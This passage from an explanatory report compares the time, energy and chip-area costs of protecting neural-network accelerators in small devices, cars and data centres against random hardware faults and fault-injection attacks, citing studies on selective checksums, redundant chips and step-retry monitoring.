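Time may not be the main constraint. Suppose a network needs a million multiply-accumulates and the board performs one per clock cycle. Processing one picture takes 8.3 milliseconds, or 16.7 if every operation is repeated. A sensor that checks one picture a second would still be idle 98% of the time. Energy is harder to spare. If the network accounts for half the device's energy use, repeating every operation shortens battery life by a third.

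The opposing argument is that a designer doesn't have to protect everything. Selective protection by Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues added only 9.9% to the running time of small networks. *Not All Errors Are Equal* took a similar approach with larger models, placing checksums on layers that do about 30% of a language model's matrix arithmetic, mostly those that compress many values into fewer. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from simulated faults.

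The same work also generated the first token twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%. The delay is small because the model reuses the processed prompt, but if a fault damages the stored prompt data, both attempts can produce the same wrong token.

All of these results come from random faults, and selective protection is less useful against an attacker, who can target the unprotected parts. The remaining low-overhead measures are counting loop iterations, repeating decisions and tagging the stored model. Tags on 4-kilobyte blocks would take up 4 kilobytes in total of the board's 2 megabytes of flash memory.

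### Vehicles

A car's accelerator leaves less of its arithmetic capacity idle than a chip that generates text one token at a time. Kosaian and Rashmi calculate that Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, a module for robots and other machines, can perform 235 8-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. They also calculate that ResNet-50 performs 122 operations per byte on high-definition images in 16-bit format. With 8-bit numbers, each value takes half as many bytes, so the figure rises to about 244. Because this exceeds 235, arithmetic limits the speed, and repeating it roughly doubles the time. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives 144 operations per byte, and repeating the arithmetic adds about 23% to the time. Individual layers differ widely, so a designer would have to time each one.

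However, the carmaker may already have paid for redundancy. Kosaian and Rashmi cite studies in which random faults caused wrong predictions often enough to violate automotive safety standards. If a car already runs the same network on two chips for safety, comparing their 1,000 class scores adds almost no overhead. Most of the extra overhead of resisting attacks then comes from the separate regulators and clocks that keep the chips independent, and from sensors and memory tags. Two chips that share a regulator could pass a test for random errors, but a single glitch could still cause identical faults in both.

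Cars with several different accelerators have another low-overhead option. *AFarePart* assigns each layer to a chip based on time, energy and how much faults there would reduce accuracy. It improved fault tolerance by up to 27.7% with little extra delay. However, the simulations flipped only the lowest four bits of 16-bit numbers, and timing faults tend to hit the high-order bits. The method also makes errors less harmful without detecting them, so an attacker could keep trying.

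### Data centres

If checksums increase the time per token by 12%, a data-centre operator with 10,000 busy accelerators needs another 1,200 to serve the same customers. At 700 watts each, the extra chips would draw 840 kilowatts. Glitch sensors that add 0.11% to the die area would not reduce the fleet's throughput, as long as false alarms are rare.

Light sensors would take up 28% of the die and add little security to an accelerator already protected by guards and locks. Voltage sensors and memory tags still help against attacks through software, and the operator can spread their design cost over many thousands of chips.

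Checks are also useful when nobody is attacking, because some chips in a large fleet are defective and silently produce wrong results. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes RetryTrigger, a program by Jiao and Yu that needs no extra hardware. It monitors the probabilities of candidate tokens and the time each step takes, and repeats any step that looks abnormal. It prevented up to 95.33% of silent errors and added 4.12% to the running time. A deliberate fault could still go undetected if it produced a confident wrong token at normal speed.

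A server has less spare arithmetic capacity when it handles more requests at once. By the roofline estimate, a server handling 100 requests at a time overnight could repeat all its arithmetic without slowing down, but with 400 at a time during the day, the repetition would double the time each step takes. Measurements by Siavashi and colleagues suggest that the real limit for repeating the arithmetic without a slowdown is well below 148 requests, so an operator would have to find it by testing before switching the checks on and off with demand.
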